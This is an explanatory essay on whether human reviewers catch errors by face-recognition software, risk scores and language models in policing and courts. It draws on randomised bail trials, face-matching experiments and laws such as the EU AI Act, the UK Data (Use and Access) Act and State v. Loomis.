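The arguments from condemnation and the right to be heard apply even when the machine works well, so better engineering would not answer them. They also require the person in charge to do something other than catch errors. A judge who checks each recommended sentence for obvious errors and signs the rest protects defendants against brittleness, but she is still Judge Joe. For the sentence to express a judgement, either she must reach it herself or public officials must have settled the rules that produced it. A school guard who dismisses a false gun alert has no such role, so neither argument would give the school a reason to keep his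 check if a better network made it unnecessary.

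## Do human reviewers catch the machine's errors?

Suppose face-search software names the wrong person in 50 of every 1,000 searches, and a reviewer checks every result. In a test on randomly chosen pairs of strangers, she mistook one pair in five for the same person, so her police force expects her to miss 10 of the 50 errors. But the software picked those 50 people from a large gallery because they look like the person in the picture, so she is more likely to mistake them for that person than she would random strangers. If she misses 70 percent of the errors, 35 get through.

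The force went wrong by assuming that the reviewer's mistakes were independent of the software's. The share of cases in which an error survives review is

P(software is wrong) × P(reviewer misses the error, given that the software is wrong)

and a test on random pairs does not measure the second factor.

The reviewer might miss the 35 errors because she finds the same faces hard to tell apart, or because of automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated output more than its reliability warrants. To separate the two causes, the force could show the 50 pairs to other reviewers without telling them that software had matched the faces. If they accepted 30 of the pairs, resemblance would explain about 30 of the 35 missed errors, and automation bias the other five.

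### A randomised trial in a bail court

The strongest evidence on how professionals use a machine's advice comes from an experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), the first report of the experiment, describes it as the first known randomised trial of how algorithmic risk scores affect real judges' decisions. The tool, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), is a points table, so the trial is evidence about oversight but not about neural networks.

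At a first hearing, the judge chose between cash bail and a signature bond, which releases the defendant without a deposit. The judge received the PSA's scores and a recommendation in a randomly selected half of the cases and decided without them in the rest. Defendants did not know whether the judge had received this advice, so it could affect their behaviour only through the judge's decision.

In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed interim data on 1,891 first arrests. Judges made the same choice as the tool in 75.5 percent of cases where they saw its recommendation and 69.9 percent of cases where they did not. Seeing the recommendation therefore increased agreement by only 5.6 percentage points. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that judges followed the advice 70 percent of the time, but judges agreed with the tool about that often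 without seeing its advice.

The researchers wanted to know whether the advice reduced errors. As in the New York bail study, they could not see how defendants given cash bail would have behaved if released, but randomisation let them measure the change in errors without knowing the total in either group. Suppose each group has 100 defendants. Without the advice, judges give signature bonds to 60 people who then stay out of trouble, and with it they give them to 62. Because defendants were assigned at random, each group contains about the same number of people who would stay out of trouble if released. If judges with the advice correctly release two more of these people, they impose unnecessary cash bail on about two fewer.

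Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in unnecessary bail or mistaken release, whether the outcome measured was a missed court date, a new crime or a new violent crime. Judges imposed cash bail in 25.2 percent of cases without the tool's advice and 25.6 percent with it. The researchers also found no clear sign that judges had become better at choosing when to depart from the advice, either when the tool recommended bail or when it recommended release.

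This does not mean that the judges should have deferred more, because the tool alone would have imposed unnecessary cash bail more often. Ben-Michael and colleagues also found that the tool's recommendations were worth showing to a judge only for defendants with fairly high scores and a warning flag for violence. Limiting the advice to those cases would have lowered the rate of wrong decisions about new crimes by just one percentage point.

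One part of the analysis did use a neural network, the language model Llama 3. The researchers gave it the same facts about each defendant and asked it to choose between bail and release. It too would have imposed unnecessary bail more often than the judges did. But no judge saw its answers, so the experiment does not show whether judges would have corrected them.

### Bail in Utah and sentencing in Virginia

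In a second trial of the PSA, in four Utah counties, judges instead made the first bail decision from a file, with no hearing and nobody to speak for either side. The file contained the charges, a paragraph or two from the arresting officer and any criminal history the judge looked up. For half of the defendants, the judge also saw the PSA.

*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analysed 9,855 first arrests from this trial. Judges released 18.3 percent of defendants without cash bail when they had no PSA, and 23.6 percent when they had one. Unlike the Wisconsin judges, who were more lenient than the tool, the Utah judges were much harsher. They imposed cash bail against a recommendation to release in 52.7 percent of cases when they did not see the recommendation, and in 46.1 percent when they did. If these are shares of all cases, as the published counts suggest, agreement with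 the tool rose from about 42 to 48 percent, close to the rise in Wisconsin, where agreement started at a very different level.

Whether the Utah judges made better decisions with the tool depends partly on value judgments. Imai and colleagues assign weights to the harm of a new crime, the harm of cash bail and the regret of imposing bail on someone who did not need it. The more weight cash bail gets, the wider the range of other assumptions under which decisions made with the tool are better. Someone who thinks bail does little harm may reach a different conclusion from the same data.

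In 2003, Virginia introduced a risk instrument to divert low-risk offenders from prison. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the economists Stevenson and Doleac found that judges there often departed from its recommendations when sentencing. An offender's age, marital status, employment and race all helped predict these departures. Age, marital status and employment were associated with more lenient sentences, but Black offenders tended to receive longer ones. A judge may have good reasons to consider an offender's job, which the score may not reflect properly. The pattern for race suggests that some overrides introduced bias instead of correcting the tool's errors.

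The instrument's influence in Virginia also fell over time, whereas automation bias would more likely have increased it as judges gave less and less thought to a familiar score. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find no evidence in this and the other studies that judges rely too much on risk scores. That conclusion is reasonable for the tools they reviewed, which are mostly simple and statistical.

### An override is not always a correction

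Frequent overrides show that judges are willing to disagree with a tool, but not that they disagree at the right times. Suppose a tool is wrong in 20 of 100 cases, and a judge reverses 30 of its recommendations at random. On average, she corrects six of the 20 errors and wrongly reverses 24 of the 80 correct recommendations. The number of errors rises from 20 to 38, but a court administrator who looked only at her override rate might think she was unusually careful.

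In the study of 62 bail judges described earlier, Angelova and colleagues tried to find out what distinguishes helpful overrides. Courts had assigned the cases at random, which let the researchers compare judges. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the researchers trained a model to predict each judge's decisions, then added facts from the case reports that the algorithm had not used, such as homelessness and a pretrial officer's recommendation. The extra facts improved the model's predictions for judges who outperformed the algorithm and worsened them for judges who did not. Plausibly, the better judges used the additional information consistently, while the others reacted to it differently from case to case. The evidence is only suggestive because the sample of judges was small.

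Laboratory studies also suggest that people make limited use of good advice. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe an experiment by Green and Chen (2019) in which people who saw an algorithm's risk assessments made more accurate predictions than those who did not. They still did significantly worse than the algorithm alone, so many of their disagreements with it must have been mistakes. The advice reduced false positives for both Black and white defendants, but it affected the two groups differently when their risk was high. In another 2019 experiment, by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, participants changed their predictions in only 7 percent of cases after seeing the algorithm's.

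Some evidence suggests larger effects outside the laboratory. Viljoen and colleagues (2019) combined 22 observational studies and found that risk tools were associated with less imprisonment (odds ratio 0.63). If half of all defendants would have been imprisoned without a tool, that ratio implies about 39 percent with one. But Viljoen and colleagues judged more than half of the studies to be at serious risk of bias, partly because courts that adopt a tool may be changing in other ways. The randomised trials are better evidence, though they cover only a few counties.

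### Passport staff and lists of lookalikes

People who review face searches for a living are bad at it. *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015) tested staff at the Australian passport office. Each participant saw a passport photograph and eight candidates, and had 18 seconds to pick the match or say there was none. Cognitec software had chosen the candidates from more than a million passport photographs. In half of the lists, the researchers replaced one candidate with an older photograph of the right person.

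The 24 staff who routinely reviewed such lists were right 48.1 percent of the time. A group of 48 untrained students and members of the public scored 47.6 percent. Answering "not there" every time would have scored 50 percent but caught no fraudulent applications.

Experience made no measurable difference among the passport staff, even though they checked about 60 lists a day and some had worked there for decades. Seven specialist examiners, who had more training and spent more of their time comparing faces, scored 69.1 percent. They missed the right person as often as everyone else but were much less likely to pick a wrong one, a mistake that in police work can put an innocent person under suspicion. Seven people are too few to establish how good examiners are in general, and these seven may have been naturally good at the task before any training. Scores among the passport staff ranged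 from 20 to 85 percent.

The study also suggests that software makes the reviewer's task harder by finding lookalikes. In an earlier experiment, people searched for a face among ten that researchers had chosen from a much smaller collection, and were wrong about 30 percent of the time. With the software's lists, untrained people were wrong more than half the time. Ageing explains part of the difference, since the adults' photographs were taken almost ten years apart. But ageing only makes it harder to recognise somebody who is in the list, and people did just as badly when the right person was missing. White and colleagues concluded that faces chosen by software from a huge database are easier to mistake for the target than faces chosen by people from a small one. A reviewer's score on ordinary photographs therefore overstates how many of the software's errors she will catch.

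These were passport photographs, which are much clearer than most security footage, but a detective can study a picture for longer than 18 seconds. The software also predates most of the recent progress in face search and may not have used a neural network. A modern network would put the right person on the list more often, but it would probably also find closer lookalikes when that person is missing from the gallery.

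People make mistakes even when no software has selected the faces. *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014) reports an experiment in which officers compared photographs with people standing in front of them. The officers accepted 14 percent of the photographs that showed somebody else. They too did no better than students.

### Long shifts and rare errors

A reviewer's accuracy also depends on working conditions. *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* cites experiments in which people had error rates of up to 20 percent on sharp, evenly lit photographs. Over a single long session, they became considerably worse at noticing that two faces belonged to different people, and they also did worse under time pressure. An officer who checks hundreds of candidates in an afternoon may therefore accept matches that she would have rejected in the morning.

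Reviewers may also miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. White and colleagues put the right person in half of the passport lists so that they could measure accuracy quickly, but one estimate puts fraud at only one application in 400. They cite research in which people checking photo identification were worse at spotting mismatches when mismatches were rare. The same could happen as software improves. If a system is wrong in 10 percent of cases and a reviewer catches 60 percent of its errors, she misses errors in 4 percent of cases. If a better version is wrong in only 1 percent of cases, but she now expects it to be right and catches only 30 percent of its errors, she misses errors in 0.7 percent of cases. The total falls because the software improved, even though she catches a smaller share. A police force that assumed she still caught 60 percent would expect 0.4 percent.

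### When the face is only a few pixels wide

The pictures that are hardest for software are also hard for people. In *Peepers & Pixels*, Merino, Pangelinan and colleagues (2025) showed 100 untrained people 320 pairs of mugshots, each with one sharp picture and one low-resolution picture. They measured resolution by the number of pixels between the eyes, which was about 200 in the British test of good pictures. Participants judged whether each pair showed the same person on a five-point scale from yes to no, with unsure in the middle.

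People were right 66.2 percent of the time at 30 pixels between the eyes, 50.7 percent at 10 pixels and 35.9 percent at 5 pixels. An answer of "unsure" apparently did not count as correct, so the last figure does not mean that people did worse than a coin toss. But they were not unsure very often. Their average certainty fell only from 79 to 71, on a scale where a definite answer scores 100, a "probably" 50 and "unsure" 0. A reviewer's confidence is therefore a poor guide to whether she can see enough to judge.

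Merino and colleagues ran the same pairs through ArcFace, a neural network. At 10 pixels, ArcFace was right 95.3 percent of the time, while people were right about half the time. A reviewer who overruled the network whenever she disagreed with it would have introduced far more errors than she removed. At 5 pixels, the network's accuracy fell abruptly to 26.6 percent, the kind of failure described earlier. People did slightly better but were still wrong or unsure about nearly two-thirds of the pairs, so they would have been a poor safeguard against the network's errors at that resolution.

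The comparison is limited because the test contains few of ArcFace's mistakes except at the lowest resolution. The researchers picked pairs that ArcFace scored as difficult, but it still classified nearly all of them correctly down to 10 pixels. The test therefore differs from a detective's review of false matches, where every pair is one the network got wrong.

Training does not fully solve the problem of poor pictures. Merino and colleagues cite a study by Norell and others in which 17 forensic experts were right on 94 to 99 percent of the best pictures but only 45 to 54 percent of the worst. They also describe a Detroit case in which an analyst rated the picture as poor but still found several features that seemed to match a man named Williams, whose photograph was only ninth on the software's list.

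### Checking an AI that is usually right

A detective can check a language model's summary by looking up its claims, which seems safer than comparing two faces by eye. But she may look mainly for evidence that the model is right. This is confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. It can strengthen automation bias, because a person who trusts the system expects it to be right before she checks.

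*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) studied people who knew that an AI system, a 2023 version of GPT-4, was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". In one study, participants read the system's long answers and researched them online. Half also received guidance from the system on how to check its claims. Both groups became more confident in the answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong. The guidance gave no overall advantage.

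In the other study, 192 people answered difficult questions with two possible answers, on which the model alone was right 75 percent of the time. Someone who always agreed with the model would therefore have scored 75 percent without catching any errors. Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers, then talked to it. This made them more accurate on questions the model had got wrong, but did not significantly improve their overall accuracy. If a reviewer's job is to catch errors, accuracy on the questions the model got wrong matters more, but a police force would also have to count the correct answers the reviewer rejected.

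Recchia and colleagues also re-examined an earlier experiment in which people working with a language model had done better than either the people or the model alone. Much of the benefit may have come from people answering when they knew the answer and deferring to the model when they did not. On factual questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. This could be because they asked more about the harder questions, but the result gives little support to the idea that questioning a model exposes its mistakes. The benefit of people's own knowledge also shrinks as models know more, though a detective who has worked on a case herself will still know things about it that no model does.

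Results from other fields are similar. Recchia and colleagues summarise a review by Vaccaro and others of 106 experiments, most of them outside criminal justice, which found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The losses were in making decisions rather than producing content. The combination usually did worse than the AI when the AI was better than the people, but tended to beat both when the people were better. Studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall effect. The Wisconsin bail trial does not fit the pattern neatly, because the judges were better than the tool but gained nothing measurable from it.

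### Does it help to judge first?

One way to reduce automation bias is for the reviewer to record her own answer before she sees the system's. Recchia and colleagues list this kind of delay among the remedies that other researchers have proposed. An output she has not seen cannot influence her first answer, though it can still influence her final one if she is allowed to change her mind.

Judging a case before seeing the algorithm's prediction also makes good advice less useful if people stick to their first answer. In the experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, participants made a prediction before seeing the algorithm's, and they kept their own 93 percent of the time. This reluctance gives reviewers some protection from the algorithm's mistakes, but it also means they seldom use its predictions to correct their own.

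The benefit of judging first depends on why the reviewer misses errors. In the example at the start, she missed 35 false matches, 30 because of resemblance and five because she trusted the software, so judging first could prevent at most five of those misses. In a face search, the software also chooses the candidates. Hiding the scores and shuffling the order would remove some clues, but the reviewer would still be looking at lookalikes.

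The gain could be larger for a risk assessment or a summary of evidence, where the reviewer might otherwise adopt the machine's assessment of the case. But she would have to read the file first, which would take the extra time described earlier.

### Why judges override and investigators accept

Judges in these studies often rejected a machine's advice, yet in the known wrongful arrests police accepted false matches, sometimes despite strong evidence against them. Part of the difference arises because the bail trials include every eligible case, whereas a wrongful arrest becomes known only if everyone who reviewed the match failed to stop it. If detectives had rejected 95 of every 100 false matches, we would still hear only about some of the other five. The known cases show that review can fail, but not that investigators usually accept the software's matches.

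The PSA score and the face match also play different parts in a decision. A judge can form her own view of a defendant from the charge and the criminal record, and weigh the score against it. A detective with a picture of a stranger has no view of who it is, and if he rejects the name a face search gives him, he may have no suspect. He can compare the two faces himself, but he is relying on the same resemblance the search found, so the check is less independent than it feels.

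Incentives probably push in the same direction. Because wrongful detention is hard to detect, a judge risks little by overriding a recommendation to release. The Utah judges did so in about half of all cases. A detective who accepts a match can move his case forward, and a mistake mainly harms somebody else. This explanation is plausible, but neither the bail trials nor the face-matching experiments tested it.

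Access to other information does not fully explain the difference. The Utah judges had only a thin file and disagreed with the tool more often than the Wisconsin judges, who held hearings. In Robert Dillon's case, the police went ahead even though they had a licence-plate search that counted against the match. Independent information helps only if the reviewer obtains it before deciding and lets it change the result.

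Checking where a person was at the time of the crime can catch errors that a second look at the face would miss. Suppose one reviewer accepts 35 false matches, and a colleague who compares the same pictures accepts 32 of them. If the colleague instead checks where each person was, and this clears 60 percent of innocent people regardless of how much they look like the culprit, only 14 errors remain.

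## What human involvement does the law require?

Many laws restrict only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, and they rarely specify how much a person must do before a decision stops being solely automated. A police force could therefore claim that a person made each decision even if an officer pressed "confirm" on every face search result without looking at the pictures.

Other laws ban certain uses of software outright, or require independent evidence, disclosure to the defendant or a chance to challenge the result. Legislators wrote few of these rules with neural networks in mind. One of the most detailed, in the European Union's AI Act, will not apply until December 2027.

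### Uses that European law bans

The AI Act regulates AI systems according to their risk, and its bans have applied since February 2025. Article 5 prohibits using AI to predict whether a person will commit a crime if the prediction is based solely on profiling or on personality traits. Profiling means the automated evaluation of someone's characteristics or behaviour. The recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the Act's articles, list examples of such characteristics, including nationality, place of residence, debts and type of car. Police therefore may not treat a man as a likely burglar just because software has found that he owes money and lives in a certain district.

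The ban does not apply to software that supports a human assessment of whether someone was involved in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked to the crime. It covers only predictions about people, so police can still use forecasts of where burglaries will happen, such as PredPol's. A tool that combines a profile with other information may also fall outside the ban, because it no longer relies "solely" on profiling. The Act then classes the tool as high-risk, so police can use it if the supplier and the force meet certain duties.

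Article 5 also prohibits police from using faces or other biometric data to identify people in public places in real time, with three exceptions. According to the text of the Act published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, police may do so to search for missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to find suspects in listed offences that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

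A court or an independent authority must normally authorise each live search in advance. A person therefore decides whether the search is necessary, but cannot know then whether it will produce a wrong match. To address that risk, the Act separately prohibits police from taking a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on the system's output. An officer might satisfy this rule by glancing at the match before making an arrest.

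The EU's Court of Justice went further in *Ligue des droits humains* (2022). The case concerned an EU directive under which police units compare airline passengers' booking data with databases and with preset criteria meant to identify possible terrorists and serious criminals. The court allowed this within strict limits, but ruled out self-learning systems that can change the criteria, or the weight each one carries, without human intervention or review. It reasoned that if nobody can find out why a program flagged a passenger, she may be unable to challenge the result in court.

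It is unclear how far this ruling applies to neural networks. A typical face-search network keeps the same weights until its developers release a new version, so it does not change its own criteria while in use. But its users cannot explain its results either, and the court's concern about remedies applies equally. A court would have to decide whether to extend a judgment about passenger data to other police tools.

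The judgment also shows how much human review can matter. In 2018 and 2019, staff who checked the flagged passengers found that the software had been wrong about at least five out of six. The court required governments to set clear and objective criteria for these checks, and authorities to prefer the reviewer's result to the software's where appropriate. A reviewer who confirmed every flag without applying the criteria would not meet these requirements.

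### When is a decision "solely" automated?

The general European rule for police is Article 11 of the Law Enforcement Directive, which member states had to apply from May 2018. It prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they have an adverse legal effect on someone or significantly affect them, but it does not define "solely". A government can still permit such decisions by passing a law that gives the person at least the right to human intervention.

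In the *SCHUFA* case (2023), the Court of Justice interpreted the same phrase in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers most organisations but not police work. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave a bank a poor score for a woman, and the bank refused her a loan. The agency argued that it had only supplied information and that the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. A German court had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost every case.

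This test depends on what people do with an output, not on whether a person was present. Suppose detectives investigate 98 of every 100 people named by a face search and never record a reason. Under the reasoning in *SCHUFA*, the search might count as the decision, even though a detective opened every investigation. This argument would be much harder to make about the Dane County judges, who departed from the Public Safety Assessment in about a quarter of cases. Article 11 uses almost the same words as the GDPR, so the reasoning may well apply to police, but *SCHUFA* did not settle that.

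Britain has kept a considerably changed version of the European rule. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose provisions on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, a decision is solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone who applies this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling. Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), a legal report for London's councils, explains that human review therefore has two roles in British data protection law. It helps determine whether a decision is solely automated, and organisations must also carry it out to comply with the law.

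"Meaningful" is an improvement on "solely", because an officer who confirms matches without looking at them is hardly meaningfully involved. But the Act does not list what a reviewer needs, such as enough time or access to the evidence. It lets a minister define meaningful involvement in regulations. Computer Weekly's *Regulating automated decision making in the Data Use and Access Bill*, written while Parliament was considering the law, warned that a government could use this power to waive restrictions where a person cannot practicably influence the technology.

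The Act also relaxed the rules on solely automated decisions. According to Inside Privacy, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, describes this as a change from a prohibition with exceptions to "a right of challenge with safeguards". The law firm Dechert notes that the relaxed rules do not cover special category data, such as information about health or ethnicity, or biometric data used to identify someone.

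The separate rules for police make a similar distinction. A force needs a person's explicit consent, or a law that requires or authorises the decision, before software can act on a face match without meaningful human involvement. It usually needs neither to automate a decision based on someone's age and criminal record. The stricter rule therefore covers face recognition, where brittleness is a known problem, but it covers a language model that assesses a case file only if the decision draws on sensitive data.

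### Rules for judges

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered whether a judge may use a risk score that the defendant cannot examine. Eric Loomis had received six years in prison after COMPAS rated him high-risk. The court allowed judges to see the scores but not to use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. A score may help a judge decide whether an offender can live safely in the community under supervision, as long as it is not the determining factor. The judge must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence.

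The court required a written warning in any report that contains COMPAS scores. Among other things, the warning must tell the judge that the company keeps its formula secret, that the scores are based on groups rather than individuals, and that some studies have raised the question of whether COMPAS rates too many minority offenders as high-risk. The US Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal in 2017, so the decision still applies in Wisconsin but does not bind courts elsewhere.

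It is hard to tell whether a judge has obeyed the rule. The judge who sentenced Loomis said he would have imposed the same sentence without the score, and nobody could test this. Suppose a judge would imprison 50 of 100 defendants without scores and 60 with them. She can justify each of the ten extra prison sentences by pointing to a serious charge or a long record, because those facts were already in the file. Nobody could detect the score's effect by reading any single file. Measuring it would take a randomised trial like the one in Dane County.

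Virginia has applied a broader rule since July 2025. A human decision-maker must be involved in decisions about pretrial detention, prosecution, sentencing, probation and parole. The defence can also challenge an AI tool's recommendation or prediction on any ground the law allows. The requirement for human involvement rules out a fully automated bail court, but it would probably allow Judge Joe, the hypothetical judge who always follows a program's recommendation, because he is involved in every sentence.

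The judiciary in England and Wales set itself a stricter standard in October 2026, in a position statement by Sir Colin Birss, its lead judge for AI. Scottish Legal News' *England* reports that, under the statement, AI may not determine the outcome of a case or replace a judge's reasoning, assessment of evidence or discretion. The responsible judge must review, verify and approve any AI-generated material used in judicial work, and remains fully accountable for it. Judges may use only approved tools, which must have no web access. The statement is the judiciary's own policy rather than an Act of Parliament.

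In 2023 Birss used ChatGPT to write part of a judgment, and he explained that he already knew the answer and could recognise an acceptable one, according to Legal Cheek. A judge who already knows the answer can verify a paragraph quickly. The courts' pilots also cover summaries and chronologies. The judge has the same duty to verify these, but checking them takes much longer because the judge has to look for omissions.

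### Two reviewers under the AI Act

The AI Act's main rule on human oversight is Article 14, which applies to high-risk systems, including many tools for police and courts. Under the official text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, a supplier must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, notice when it malfunctions, override or stop it, and "remain aware" of automation bias.

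Most of these duties concern what a reviewer is able to do, so a supplier could meet them even if reviewers rarely caught an error. Awareness of automation bias may not help much, since participants in a study by Recchia and colleagues became more confident in false answers even though they knew the system made mistakes.

Article 14 is more specific about remote biometric identification, which includes searching for a face from security footage. Nobody may act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. However, the article does not require the second person to use different evidence. In the earlier example, the force would have complied fully even though a colleague who compared the same pictures removed only three of the 35 remaining errors.

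The recital that explains the rule makes it look even weaker. As reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, it allows one of the two people to be the system's operator and suggests that it could be enough for the software to log the two verifications automatically. Such a log can record that two officers pressed "confirm" at different times, but not whether either of them studied the faces.

Police may not have to follow the two-person rule. Article 14 exempts systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where the requirement is deemed disproportionate under EU or national law. A wrong match is particularly dangerous in these fields because it can lead to arrest or deportation. The exemption may make sense for an urgent search for a kidnapped child, but the article does not limit it to emergencies.

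These duties were due to apply from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for this group of systems. Until then, police in the EU must obey the Law Enforcement Directive and the bans in Article 5 of the AI Act, but not the Act's detailed rules on oversight.

In *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police*, the force told the court that officers looked at every live face recognition match before anyone approached the person. The English Court of Appeal ruled in 2020 that this check did not satisfy the force's duty to consider whether its software might be biased by race or sex, partly because people also make mistakes when they identify faces. British police therefore cannot rely on a human check as a substitute for testing the software.

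### Independent evidence: the Williams settlement

Detroit's police must follow a rule that addresses the mistake in Robert Dillon's case more directly. In January 2020 they arrested Robert Williams on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop in 2018. A face search had returned his old driving licence photograph as one of several candidates, and a security contractor had then picked him from a line-up. The contractor had watched the shop's footage but had not seen the theft. The police held Williams for about 30 hours, and prosecutors later dropped the case.

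Williams sued, and the city settled in June 2024 for $300,000 and new rules. Detroit police may not arrest someone based only on a face search, or on a face search followed by a line-up. They may not show a witness a line-up that includes a photograph of someone identified by a face search unless independent and reliable evidence links that person to the crime. The settlement also required training on the weaknesses of face recognition and an audit of cases since 2017 in which police had used it to obtain an arrest warrant. A federal court can enforce the agreement for four years.

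If Jacksonville Beach had followed these rules, Scott O'Connell would have needed other evidence against Dillon before the restaurant's manager saw Dillon's photograph. The licence-plate search found nothing, so it would not have provided that evidence. In Jalil Richardson's case, the police could not have shown either witness his photograph based on the search result alone.

The Detroit rules restrict what evidence can justify an arrest, so an extra signature does not help an officer satisfy them. One drawback is that when a face search finds the right man but the police have no other evidence, they have to keep looking for some or let him go. How well the rules work also depends on how strictly officers and judges interpret "independent and reliable". For example, evidence that a suspect lives in the same city as the shop is independent of his face, but hundreds of thousands of other people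 live there too. The settlement also binds only Detroit.

### Telling the defendant

People can challenge a machine's result only if they know that a machine produced it. Since January 2026, California has required police to disclose in an official report if any of it was written with AI, and to name the program. The officer must sign the report to confirm that he has reviewed the contents and that the facts are correct. The police must also keep the first draft for as long as they keep the report, together with a record of who used the program and which recordings it drew on.

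An officer can sign a report without reading it closely, so the signature alone may be another nominal human step. But a defence lawyer who obtains the draft can compare it with the recording and the signed report, and ask the officer in court why he left an error in place. Whether a particular defendant sees the draft still depends on the rules about what prosecutors must hand over.

American courts have disagreed about how much of a facial recognition search the defence may see. Willie Allen Lynch, whom Jacksonville detectives arrested after a low-confidence match, wanted the other photographs that the software had returned. A Florida appeal court rejected his argument in 2018, partly because he could not show that those photographs would have helped him, although he had no way to show this without seeing them. But in *State v. Arteaga* (2023), a New Jersey appeal court ordered prosecutors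 to give the defence details of the search, including the software's error rates.

The difference matters when a system returns a list of candidates. If the defendant scored 0.71 and four other people scored 0.70, a jury might reasonably doubt that the software had distinguished him from them. If the next candidate scored 0.40, the list would count against him. A human reviewer who saw the whole list might know which was the case, but a defendant who sees only his own name and score cannot tell.

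### A right that disappears when a person is involved

British law gives people subject to a significant, solely automated decision the right to be told about it, make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. In recruitment, according to DLA Piper (2026), an employer must clearly explain the logic of the process, and a brief reference in a general privacy notice is not enough.

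Police have more freedom because they can withhold the safeguards when this is necessary to avoid, for instance, obstructing an investigation. They must then reconsider the decision themselves as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. This exception is understandable, since a suspect who learns that software has flagged him may destroy evidence. But the person who reconsiders the decision works for the force that made it and does not hear from the suspect.

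The safeguards apply only to decisions made without meaningful human involvement. Suppose software rates a prisoner as dangerous and an officer spends 40 seconds approving a move to a stricter prison. If that check counts as meaningful, the prisoner loses the specific right to have someone else look at the decision. The organisation therefore has a reason to argue that even a brief check is meaningful, and the prisoner, who was not in the room, is poorly placed to prove otherwise. He may have other remedies, such as a complaint or a claim for judicial review, but those take longer and often need a lawyer.

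### Attempts to define meaningful involvement

Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights tried to close this gap. Its report *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, published in September 2026, concludes that British law on AI is patchy and that people harmed by AI may get no redress. One of its examples is prisoner-profiling software that disproportionately affects Black and minority ethnic people. The committee's special adviser was Karen Yeung, who with Harkens made the constitutional argument about custody officers.

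The committee wants stronger safeguards for automated decisions, arguing that a human in the loop is not enough if that person lacks the information or independence to scrutinise the outcome properly (Legal Cheek, *MPs call for new AI law to protect human rights*, 2026). In *Human rights in the loop* (2026), Crick explains that independence here means forming an objective view, not one simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that the reviewer needs permission to disagree and the practical power to do so in the time available.

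This is a demanding test for a face search. An officer who sees a match score of 93 percent before she compares the pictures may not form an independent view, and she has little information if nobody tells her how many faces the software searched. The test would be easier to meet for a bail decision where the judge reads the file and hears the defendant. It also makes the quality of a review a question of fact, which somebody has to investigate in each case.

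The committee's other proposals would reduce reliance on the human reviewer. Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, describes a proposed AI law that would require approval for high-risk systems before use and make both developers and users take steps to prevent harm. Organisations would have to disclose when they use AI that significantly affects people and explain fully what they use it for. An independent regulator could take dangerous systems off the market. British regulators currently cannot test AI systems before release, according to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*. A school could therefore end up using a brittle gun detector with the guard who checks its alerts as the only safeguard.

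The ICO was less worried, and told the committee that it did not consider the problems insurmountable under existing law. According to SCL, a society for technology lawyers, the government's reply did not commit to an AI bill or a statutory regulator, and promised only to keep the current framework under review. The committee's test of informed and independent review is therefore a recommendation that no British organisation has to follow, although a court or the ICO could interpret "meaningful" the same way.

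SCL also reports that the government wants more AI in the criminal courts, including for disclosure and for assessing whether cases are ready for trial, with safeguards that include human oversight. Disclosure was among the uses that worried Alex Murray when he told some police forces to pause. Human oversight of disclosure will achieve little unless somebody has time to look for documents the software missed.

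### The planned British law on face recognition

In November 2026 the British government announced a statutory framework that, if Parliament agrees, will govern police use of face recognition and other biometric and similar technologies. According to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), a new watchdog could ask a court to stop a force from using a tool if the force broke the rules. Forces could use only technology that had passed independent tests for bias, and would have to show that each use was proportionate and based on intelligence. The framework will also apply to other public bodies, according to the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026).

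The announcement does not specify what an officer must check before acting on a match. Neil Basu, a former head of counter-terrorism policing, welcomed the plans on the understanding that a police officer would make the final decision, but the measures concern software, watchdogs and codes. William Webster, who currently oversees police use of biometrics as the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, supports the proposals. But in his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he asks what meaningful oversight will look like in practice, and which safeguards will go into the law rather than a code of practice.

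Whether the rules are set in a law or a code affects what happens when police break them. Big Brother Watch, a civil liberties group, objects that codes offer little legal accountability if police breach them, and wants the government to stop expanding face recognition until the safeguards exist. The power to seek an injunction partly answers this objection, but the Home Office intends it for extreme cases, so a court would probably never hear about a single officer who confirms matches carelessly. The details will come in the government's Police Reform Bill.

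Law360 Canada's *Ontario urged to regulate AI use in criminal justice sector* reports that in October 2026 a law reform institute urged Ontario to adopt a broad framework for AI in criminal justice. The institute warned that without one, people would face more police surveillance and privacy violations. This too is a recommendation and does not bind the province's police or courts.

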